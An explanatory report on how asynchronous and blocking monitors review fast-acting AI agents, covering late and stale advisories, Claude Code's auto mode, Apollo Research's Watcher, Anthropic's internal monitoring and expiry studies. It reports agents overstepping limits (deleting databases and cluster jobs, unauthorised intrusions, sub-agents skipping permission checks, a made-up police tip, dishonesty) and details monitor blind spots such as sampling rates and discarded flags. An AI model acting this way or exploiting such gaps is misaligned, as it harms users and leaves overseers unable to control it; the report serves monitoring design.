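# Stale and delayed advisories from asynchronous monitors of fast-acting AI agents

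## What is an asynchronous monitor, and when is its advice late or stale?

An asynchronous monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that checks an AI agent's actions without making the agent wait for the result. Its advice may therefore be late, arriving after the action it concerns, or stale, describing a situation that has since changed. Designers accept this because careful checking takes time, and an agent that waits for every check gets less done.

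Programmers knew a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. A program checks a condition, such as whether a user may open a file, and acts on the result a moment later, when the condition may no longer hold. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. With AI agents, the gap can last seconds or minutes, and the agent is often changing things in the meantime.

### A coding agent and its monitor

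An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

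The model cannot delete anything itself. It writes a command, and the runtime, which is the software around the agent, carries it out. A review can stop an action only because the runtime can also hold or refuse a command. A monitor is whatever judges the action. In Anthropic's auto mode, it is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The monitor's judgement is the verdict. The advisory is the message that carries the verdict to the runtime or the agent, and it may be an approval, a warning, a refusal or an order to stop. The distinction matters because a monitor can reach a verdict in a second and the advisory can then go undelivered for an hour.

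Auto mode uses blocking, or synchronous, review, so the deletion cannot run until the monitor has finished. Under asynchronous review, the same monitor would run alongside or behind the agent without holding it up, and the branches would probably be gone before the monitor reached a verdict.

A review can block an action only if the system holds the action until the review is done, and labels are a poor guide to whether it does. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitoring system that separates decision events from observation events. The system sends a decision event before an operation and holds the operation until the monitors answer. An observation event only reports. A request that the log marks as "before" the action is still an observation if nothing holds the action back, and a verdict on it can prompt a later reaction but cannot prevent that operation. *Engineering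 Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes much the same point about approval gates, noting that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action can still run.

Commercial runtimes let the developer choose whether a check blocks the agent or runs in parallel with it. In Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook (a check that the user attaches to some point in the agent's work) blocks by default. One setting makes it run in the background instead, but a refusal then has no effect because the action has already finished. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks where starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more.

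### Thirty seconds behind

Suppose the agent completes an action every two seconds and an advisory takes 30 seconds to arrive. The agent finishes a command at second 0, and the monitor captures its evidence at that moment. By the time the advisory arrives, the agent has completed 15 more actions. The advisory covers only the first action, and all the later ones may depend on that action.

Two seconds per action is fast for an agent, though some measured agents come close. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to a commercial model and 30 calls to web services that stood in for tools. The medians were 4.23 and 0.97 seconds, so a step of one model call and one tool call takes about five seconds. The agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 3.75 seconds per step, and the one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) averaged 1.88 seconds to plan an action. At those speeds,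 a verdict that takes 30 seconds arrives roughly five, eight and 15 actions late, respectively. The time per action also varies within an agent's work. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' activity records, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls finished in under a second, while the average over all calls in the data was 16.8 seconds because a few were very long. A 30-second delay may therefore cover a burst of quick edits or a small part of one slow call.

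Four moments on the timeline matter, and an approval shows them better than a warning does. Suppose the command at second 0 read from a database. The monitor's evidence included a settings file naming a test copy, and at second 28 it approves further work on that database. The approval arrives at second 30. At second 40 the agent tries to alter a table, and the runtime allows it because of the approval.

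| Moment | Clock | Further actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence captured | 0 s | 0 |
| Verdict issued | 28 s | 14 |
| Advisory delivered | 30 s | 15 |
| Advisory used | 40 s | 20 |

How old is the approval when the runtime relies on it? Counting from the verdict gives 12 seconds and counting from delivery gives ten, and both flatter it. The right answer is 40, because second 0 was the monitor's last contact with the facts. That first moment is the grounding time, and age at use is the sum of all three intervals after it:

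(issued − captured) + (delivered − issued) + (used − delivered) = 28 + 2 + 10 = 40 seconds.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) applies this rule to AI models that approve changes in self-adjusting systems such as sensor networks. It converts the age into a number of system steps, K = ⌈Δ / T⌉, where Δ is the time from evidence to use, T is the time between steps, and the brackets round up. In the paper's example, a two-second delay in a system that steps every quarter of a second gives K = 8. The database approval gives 40 / 2 = 20. So a short delay in a fast system can allow more change than a long delay in a slow one.

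K counts only opportunities for change. All 20 actions may have left the settings file unchanged, in which case the approval is as good as it ever was. A faster monitor can reduce only its own part of the sum. If it took eight seconds instead of 28, the approval would still be 20 seconds old at use, provided the runtime still held it for ten seconds.

### Late, stale and wrong

A late advisory arrives after the action it judges has run. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. If a monitor had taken 30 seconds to judge that call, its warning would have arrived about 21 seconds after the data was gone. The warning would have been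 true and the facts behind it unchanged, since the agent had deleted the data without permission, but it would have missed the commit point, the last moment at which the system can withhold an action's effect.

A warning can come too late for part of a long action but in time for the rest. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, a warning at second 30 would have come too late for about 14,000 files but in time to save the other 34,000, if the runtime could interrupt the deletion.

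An advisory is stale when someone uses it after the facts it was based on may have changed. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a support agent with a tool that cancels customers' orders. The run pauses before the cancellation, and if the human reviewer needs time, the application stores the run and resumes it later. Suppose the order ships overnight, and the reviewer approves the cancellation the next morning using the previous evening's record. The approval cannot be late, since the cancellation has not run, but it is stale because the record predates the shipment.

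Blocking review prevents late advice, but the advice can still be stale. Ferrando proves that a blocking monitor can prevent unsafe effects, but the proof assumes that checks and effects alternate, so that the monitor judges each action against what has happened so far. When operations run concurrently, an ordered log is not enough. The system must also guarantee that nothing else takes effect between the check and the release.

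An advisory can also be both late and stale. For example, an agent writes a password into line 14 of a configuration file, and 30 seconds later it receives a warning to delete line 14. The warning is late because the edit has already run. It is also stale because the agent has since reorganised the file, so the password is now on line 20 and line 14 contains something the program needs. If the agent deletes line 14 as instructed, it will break the program and leave the password in the file.

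The definition of staleness uses "may have" because a runtime usually cannot tell whether the facts have changed without checking again, and the aim is to avoid that extra work. It therefore has to treat a verdict as stale whenever the facts may have changed. Shraga and colleagues use "stale" more narrowly, for a verdict that is no longer valid. Under the wider definition, many stale approvals are still correct.

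Some verdicts are already wrong when the monitor issues them. Anthropic tested auto mode's monitor on 52 real actions in which its coding agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and the monitor let about nine (17%) through. Auto mode delivers its verdicts before the action runs, so these approvals were not late. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A newer verdict from the same monitor would quite likely repeat the mistake.

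A measure of staleness has to exclude approvals that were already wrong when checked. For their main measure of expiry, Shraga and colleagues take only approvals that were right when checked and calculate the share that had become wrong by the time of use. In a separate test of four AI judges, they counted every approval that was invalid at use, and they caution that this figure includes approvals that were never right as well as expired ones.

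### Where the delay comes from

The 30 seconds in the example is a sum, and its parts behave very differently.

The first step is log collection, in which the agent's machine has to record the action and send the record to the monitor. Records may also arrive out of order. Ferrando's system orders events by delivery rather than by timestamp, so if a record is delayed, its event appears too late in the monitor's sequence.

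Many asynchronous monitors work in batches. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* describes a product that reviews coding agents. By default, its scheduler checks every five minutes for sessions that are due for review. A session that falls due at a random moment waits two and a half minutes on average for the next check, during which the agent in the example would take 75 actions. The product's most thorough scheduled review starts only after a session has been inactive for an hour. By then the agent has normally finished, so the effects its actions have had in the meantime matter more than the number of further actions it has taken.

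A review that is due then waits in a queue for a free worker, and the wait grows whenever records arrive faster than the monitor processes them. In Apollo Research's product, a review that a user requests can move ahead of other queued work, and the product retries a failed scheduled review an hour later.

The monitor's inference time depends heavily on how much it writes. The monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes one token, allow or block, and takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. *SAFETY SENTRY* compared two monitors on the same hardware. One took 0.15 seconds to write about three tokens, just "safe" or "unsafe". The other took 1.57 seconds to write 78 tokens, which included a reason and sometimes a question for the user. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, the monitor sends its objections to the agent, which then plans again. This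 exchange added 5.10 seconds per step on average and 24.17 seconds at worst.

Human review can take any length of time because the reviewer may be in a meeting or asleep, so OpenAI's guide has the application store a paused run.

How a monitor's advice is delivered affects when, or whether, the agent receives it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code gives a background hook's output to the agent on the next turn of the conversation. If the session is idle, the output waits until the user next does something, unless the developer has chosen a kind of hook that can wake the agent. If a scripted session ends before the hook finishes, Claude Code kills the hook and the agent never gets its result. Apollo Research's asynchronous review sends its grades to a dashboard and can trigger a chat notification, but it sends nothing to the agent, so a person has to read the grades and step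 in.

Most published timings concern inference, perhaps because it is the easiest part to measure on a test bench. In deployed asynchronous review, inference may well be one of the smaller delays. Its worst case in these measurements is 24 seconds, while a five-minute schedule or an unread notification can add much more, so a faster model would do little for such a system.

Builders can shorten the delay but cannot eliminate it while the agent keeps acting, so they face two decisions. The first is how the runtime should handle advice it has already received, including whether a 40-second-old approval still permits the change to the table and what to do when a warning arrives about a database that no longer exists. The second is whether, before an action, the runtime should let the agent proceed on old advice, let it proceed without advice, or make it wait for a new verdict.

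## What is gained and lost by reviewing actions after they run?

An asynchronous monitor can spend an hour on a verdict and read everything the agent did, but its finding can only help someone stop the next action or contain or repair the damage. Blocking review can prevent the harm, but the agent has to wait during every check, and the monitor has to judge each action before its consequences are known. AI control research, which seeks ways to get safe work out of AI models that may be acting against their operators' wishes, studies the same trade-off.

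In the earlier example, the agent acted every two seconds and an advisory took 30. If the agent waited for an advisory every time, each action would take 32 seconds and an hour's work would take 16 hours. If only one action in 20 had to wait, the average would fall to 3.5 seconds and the same work would take an hour and three quarters.

Slow controls also tempt people to get rid of them. An article for software architects from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that requiring approval for every step either makes the system too slow to use or leads teams to quietly bypass the controls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with manual approval prompts switched off, and that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove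 carelessness.

### Apollo Research's Watcher

Watcher, Apollo Research's product for reviewing coding agents, runs both kinds of review on the same session. The agent pauses during blocking review, so the stages go from fastest to slowest, and most calls never reach the slow ones:

1. **Tool settings.** An administrator can set a tool to always allow, always deny or always flag, and Watcher then decides instantly.
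2. **Command rules.** These match the text of a command. A rule can allow the command, deny it, send it to a grading model or send it straight to a person. The default rules approve routine commands, such as one that looks up the test results for a proposed code change.
3. **Triage.** A fast, cheap model scores the call. A low score lets the call proceed at once, and any other score passes it to the next stage. Triage cannot deny anything.
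4. **Gateway review.** A second model scores the call from 1 to 10. Watcher compares the score with the thresholds for that tool and allows the call, denies it or escalates it.
5. **Human escalation.** The developer answers in the coding agent's ordinary permission prompt.

The second stage has a small version of the time-of-check problem. A command may contain a variable or another command whose result the machine fills in only at run time, so what runs can differ from the text the rule matched. Watcher sends such commands to a grading model instead of letting a rule approve them.

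How much Watcher can block depends on the agent. With Claude Code, every tool call goes through the stages. With OpenAI's Codex, Watcher can block only the calls for which Codex requests approval, and other calls run without a prior decision. An organisation can also choose an "observe" mode, in which the same graders run in the background and Watcher records their denials without blocking the calls.

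Apollo Research gives blocking review a time budget of seconds and gives "trailing review" a generous one, because trailing review runs on a server behind the session. Trailing review looks for wrong diagnoses, premature claims of completion, ignored instructions and work that spreads beyond the request. A monitor can easily miss these if it judges one call at a time. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix one test, and the agent rewrites 12 files. Each edit might pass on its own, and the problem shows only when a reviewer reads them together. Watcher's gateway grader receives the earlier part of the session as context, but it has to give its verdict before the later edits exist.

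Deep Review, the most thorough trailing review, waits for an hour of inactivity. If an agent does something harmful at 9:00 and keeps working until noon, Deep Review cannot begin until 13:00, four hours after the action. Watcher also limits scheduled reviews to one per session in 24 hours, so work that resumes in the afternoon may not get another until the next day unless someone asks for it.

A session qualifies for a scheduled Deep Review only if at least one of its calls received a gateway score of 7 or more. Triage scores and rule decisions do not count. This saves money but is awkward, because it excludes sessions made up entirely of steps that looked harmless on their own, where reading the whole record would add most. The session's owner can still request a Deep Review.

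### Auto mode's tiers and error rates

Claude Code's auto mode also delays only some actions. Anthropic describes three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own rules allow. The second covers edits inside the project folder, which skip the monitor because the user can review them later through version control. Auto mode thus relies on after-the-fact review for changes that are easy to inspect and usually easy to undo. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and the launch of other agents, and these actions go to the monitor.

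That monitor works in two stages. First, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers with a single word. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the model takes the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the model can reuse nearly all its earlier processing.

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions, including the 52 "overeager" ones in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

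| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged. It can overturn a block but cannot add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Going by the rates in the table, it overturned about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions.

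If one call in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage would avoid about 800 false alarms over 10,000 calls and let roughly one more overeager action through. Most users would accept that if the action deleted a scratch file, but they might not if it deleted a production database.

The miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions. If these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. But Anthropic assembled them from cases in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

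A single false alarm does little harm, because auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, and the agent usually does. Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem, because auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 235 checked calls, which would make long unattended work nearly impossible. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls.

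Other safety checks have reduced computation in the same way. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on traffic that looked risky.

Auto mode also reviews a whole history of actions when a sub-agent finishes. A sub-agent is a second agent that takes over part of the first agent's work. The monitor checks the handover beforehand and can refuse it. Afterward, it reviews the sub-agent's full list of actions, which may reveal that something the sub-agent read while working led it away from its task. By then the actions have run, so if the monitor finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

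### Human approval as blocking review

A person who clicks "approve" is also a blocking monitor, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between people and auto mode. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer, but nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

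Testers refused the dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Both allowed the other 110. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer with a production database at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline within sessions is what anyone who has clicked through a long series of prompts would expect. Making an agent wait for a person adds little safety if that person has stopped reading.

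Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

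Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced an extension to most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Because the action waits for its review, a blocking monitor can also check the current state just before the action runs, which no later review can do. Auto mode, for example, now fixes one kind of stale information by giving its monitor the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

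### How Anthropic watches its own agents

Internally, Anthropic relies heavily on review after the fact. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two monitors that read the records of employees' agents. Both monitors ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

One monitor reads only the agent's output, including its written reasoning. For most employees, it covers all such reasoning-based output from the most common agent runtimes and 5% of the rest where there are signs of tool use. The other monitor also reads the input, which shows what led up to the action. It reads 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common runtime called a tool, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads everything the first monitor flags.

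If the draws are independent, sampling 25% of such exchanges gives the second monitor a 94% chance of reading at least one in a session with ten of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At 0.2%, the chance is 2%. Since the input usually includes the earlier conversation, one late sample can expose an early mistake. Sampling also adds delay, because a mistake in one exchange may be found only when the monitor draws a later one.

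People cannot read everything that the monitors flag, so a second stage discards common false alarms, including about 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads inputs. It then summarises what remains and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 records a week. Anthropic tested this stage by mixing five records from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. The stage passed on four of them, but five records are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often it catches such cases.

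Even when this kind of review comes days later, staff can reverse the action, search for others like it, block similar ones and change how the company trains its next model. Anthropic considers this a significant defence against harm it can recover from, but calls asynchronous monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for unrecoverable actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) keeps this distinction and makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

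The April document also argues that a monitor need not catch the first bad action, because a model that misbehaves once will probably do so again. Suppose a model has *n* equally good opportunities and attempts each with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attempt is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. That maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls to about 37% as *n* grows. So with three or more opportunities, the model is more likely than not to make either no attempt or at least two, and a second attempt gives the monitor another chance to catch it.

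The argument works for harm that the company can absorb a few times. If a monitor has an independent probability *d* of catching each attempt, it takes 1/*d* attempts on average to get the first catch, which is 1.25 attempts when the monitor catches 80% and 500 when it catches 0.2%. This calculation also assumes that someone responds to a catch before the next attempt. When agents act fast and researchers read 50 records a week, several attempts could easily happen within one round of review. Anthropic itself makes an exception for attacks in which the first success would prevent the model from making further ones.

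Reviewing actions after they run finds problems that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's monitoring found several cases of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that no other check had caught. Looking across requests also helps detect misuse by outsiders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and caught several of them only by examining many requests over time.

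### When the damage came first

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster by mistake. The first-stage monitor correctly flagged both exchanges, but neither case reached a researcher through the monitoring system. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it focused on the kinds of action that could lead to catastrophe. A faster or more accurate first-stage model would not have helped the alerts get through.

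Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged record before anyone reads it. GovAI, a research organisation, identifies this reporting weakness in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* and asks companies to report what share of synthetic attacks reaches a human reviewer and how long detection takes.

Monitoring could not flag another deletion at Anthropic because, according to ai.rud.is, the company did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions led the agent to launch sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record.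 It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. However, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its after-the-fact monitoring still missed some employees and some use of its most sensitive clusters.

In another case, during a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged and held the commands before they ran. The mistake was similar to the earlier job deletions, but the staff had nothing to rebuild.

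Other problems took hours or months to discover. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone noticed, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Stopping such an exposure limits how many people see the data, but it cannot undo the disclosure to those who already saw it.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days later. The police system had marked it as spam, which contained the harm, but the department still called the delay unacceptable.

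The longest gap involved intrusions into other organisations' computers. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed a group of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR. Those records showed a fourth intrusion, which Anthropic dates to January 2026, seven months before it was found.

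OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents is quick compared with these gaps. It reviews interactions within 30 minutes after they end and sends suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief Australia. The publication adds that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before actions run. A 30-minute delay is short enough to undo most changes to code, but far too long to stop something like the database deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

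In the worst of these cases, the company did not collect the record, did not sample it, or discarded the flag before a person read it. A typical review time is therefore a poor guide to exposure. If a system reviews half its records in ten minutes and never reviews the rest, its average delay for completed reviews is ten minutes, but half the harmful actions go unseen. Blocking review avoids this problem for the actions it holds, because an action without a verdict does not run unless the runtime has a rule for letting it through.

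### What Anthropic changed after the summer of 2026

The intrusions exposed a gap in how Anthropic monitored its tests. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a new classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments.

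Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and ran monitors over the records of recent tests. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach outside systems. They did find several environments with faulty settings that models had used, and Anthropic is now repairing them. Each repair removes the fault for later runs, though the review came too late to affect the run that revealed it.

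Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after it found the police tip and other unintended contact with outside websites. Neither kind of review now has to stop an agent in those evaluations from submitting a form to a real police department.

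## How often does a correct verdict become wrong before it is used?

In five simulated systems, between 3% and 25% of correct approvals were wrong eight steps later. Those systems manage things like radio networks and job queues, so the figures don't transfer directly to AI agents that use tools. For such agents, the evidence shows that approvals expire in real products and that the conditions that cause this are common, but nobody seems to have published a rate.

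### From a file to an insurance claim

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the gap between check and use with a program that has full administrator rights and edits files for ordinary users. The program checks whether the user may change the file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name and writes to it. If the name starts pointing to a different file between the two steps, the program writes to a file that the user had no right to change, even though the check was correct for the original file.

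Programmers have good fixes for this case. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can refer to the file directly instead of by name, or check and use the file in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Shortening the gap between the check and the use helps less, and MITRE notes that it does not fix the problem.

A monitor can rarely use either repair, because its verdict often depends on facts that other people and programs keep changing. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The payment would still go to the right person for the right claim, but the claim is now above the limit and needs senior review.

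Sometimes another approved action makes a correct verdict wrong. Peng and Wu's *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two operations draw on one team's budget. Each is checked when the team has spent 9 credits, and each is correctly approved because there is room for one more operation. Both then go ahead, and spending reaches 11, which is over the limit. The gap between check and action may have lasted only milliseconds, and a slow human review would make it longer.

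### Replaying old decisions in five simulators

Shraga and colleagues measured how often approvals expire. To separate the effect of time from the judge's errors, they used a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same facts.

In DeltaIoT, a simulated sensor network, the rule accepts an action only if the network is losing no more than 10% of its data packets. Suppose the controller proposes an action at step 100, when the loss is 8%, so the rule accepts it. The researchers then apply the rule to the same action under the conditions at step 108 of the same recording. If the loss is now 12%, the approval has expired. They call this fixed-action replay and repeated it for gaps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps.

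The gaps are in steps because the simulators have no common clock. A gap of K = 8 steps lasts two seconds in a system that takes four steps a second, but eight minutes in one that takes one step a minute. A monitor's delay also varies, so K varies too. If a check in the faster system usually takes two seconds but occasionally takes ten, K is usually 8 but occasionally 40, and the median delay does not reflect the slowest checks.

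| Simulated system | What it manages | Verdicts that differed after one step and after eight | Correct approvals that had expired after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Sensor network | About 48%, then 48.4% | 24.0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud simulator | About 48% at both | 24.7% |
| mRUBiS | Self-repairing online marketplace | 16.5%, then 32.7% | 13.8% |
| SWITCH | Choice of image-recognition model | Roughly flat | 6.8% |
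| SimDex | Job queue | Low throughout, 5.3% at eight | 3.4% |

The rate of changed verdicts covers every proposed action, including those that the rule refused at first but would have accepted later. The expiry rate leaves out these refusals, which prevent some useful work but do no harm, so it is the better measure of danger. The two rates come from separate sets of runs, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

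The third measure comes from Shraga and colleagues, who had four language models approve or reject actions in DeltaIoT, then calculated the share of each model's approvals that were invalid eight steps later. That share ranged from 11.5% to 36.8%.

An invented example shows how the three measures can differ in the same system. Suppose the controller proposes 100 actions, and the rule accepts 60 and refuses 40. Eight steps later, nine of the 60 have become unacceptable and 11 of the 40 have become acceptable. The verdict has changed for 20% of the actions, while 15% of the correct approvals have expired.

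An AI judge reviews the same 100 actions and approves 70, of which 55 are acceptable and 15 are not. By the time the approvals are used, eight of the 55 acceptable actions have become unacceptable and 11 of the 15 are still unacceptable, so 19 of the 70 approvals (27%) are invalid. An instant judge would have avoided the eight that expired but still made all 15 errors.

The judges' figures include such errors, so they can't be used to estimate how much a faster monitor would help. They can't be used to rank the judges either, because each judge approved a different set of actions. The lowest figure, 11.5%, is less than half the 24.0% expiry rate for correct approvals in the same system. This may be because a cautious judge mainly approves actions well inside the limit, and those approvals take longer to become wrong.

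The judges were also weak by current standards. Two were open models with half a billion and one billion parameters, and the others were Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but its correct verdicts could still become wrong if packet loss rose after it answered.

### Why some curves are flat

Older approvals were clearly worse than newer ones only in mRUBiS. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, nearly half the verdicts had changed after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference.

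A simple model, which is not part of the study, can produce all these shapes. Suppose that a share *p* of actions is acceptable at any moment, and let *λ* measure how strongly conditions persist from one step to the next, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The share of verdicts that differ after K steps is then

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *λ*ᴷ).

If half of all actions are acceptable and *λ* is 0, each step is like a new coin toss, so half the verdicts differ whether one step has passed or eight. If *λ* is 0.9, only 5% differ after one step, but 28% differ after eight. A curve can also be both flat and low, as SimDex's is, if nearly all actions are acceptable at every step, because few verdicts can then change.

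The real curves are less regular. The mRUBiS curve rises overall but dips in places, and the longer gaps exclude actions near the end of a recording because there is no later step to compare them with. Shraga and colleagues say that DeltaIoT and SimTune may cross their limits often or have conditions that persist only weakly, but that the cause can't be identified from the curves alone.

The benefit of a faster monitor depends on how the share of changed verdicts grows with delay. In mRUBiS, cutting the delay from eight steps to one would roughly halve that share. In DeltaIoT, it would make almost no difference, because nearly all the changes happen within the first step. Such a system needs a check at the moment of use or a larger safety margin. The study's remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, rejects approvals that look likely to expire, and it cut the expiry rates to between 0% and 1.8%.

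### What the simulators leave out

All five systems are simulators, and each test depends on a single number, such as packet loss or average delay. A monitor for a coding agent has to judge whether the user wanted a deletion or whether a settings file names the right database. These facts may stay the same for days and then change completely with one edit, so we can learn little about them from an average rate of change in a sensor network.

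Replay also leaves out the effect of the delay itself. Suppose the controller's action at step 100 reduced packet loss, so the recording shows a healthier network at step 108. If the controller had waited for a verdict, the loss might have stayed high or become worse. Some problems also clear up without any action, so the measured rates could be too high or too low. They are good evidence that correct approvals can expire in substantial numbers and that the numbers vary widely between systems, but they are poor estimates for any particular deployment.

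### Approvals that failed in real products

Evidence from real agents comes mainly from security advisories, which are public notices of a software flaw and its fix, not advisories from a monitor. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 such notices: 13 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, two for Claude Code, and two for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Each notice had to name a patched version, some form of permission, and a lasting effect that the permission did not cover. The paper excludes forged approvals, mistakes in reading commands, actions that nobody had approved, and four disputable cases.

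In five of the 17 cases, the approval outlived a change:

| Product | What the approval covered | What changed before the action ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The contents of the script |
| OpenClaw | A command | The search path, so the command ran another program |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The link to the folder, which now led elsewhere |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The policy, which had become stricter |
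| Cursor | A tool server listed in a settings file | The command in that entry |

The script case closely resembles MITRE's file example. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's approval covered the text of the command, which stayed the same even if the script it ran changed. The first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied the approval to the contents of the file for shell scripts and a few other kinds. Even people who knew exactly what the flaw was had trouble listing everything an approval depended on. A review on 8 March found two more kinds the first fix had missed, and the full fix followed on 9 March.

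In the queue case, a verdict could become wrong without any change to the action or to a file. GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026) records that OpenClaw did not check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them, so an action could run under rules that the operator had since tightened. In Cursor, approvals did not expire. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) reports that versions up to 1.2.4 kept trusting an approved entry after someone had edited its command, which could happen months after the approval.

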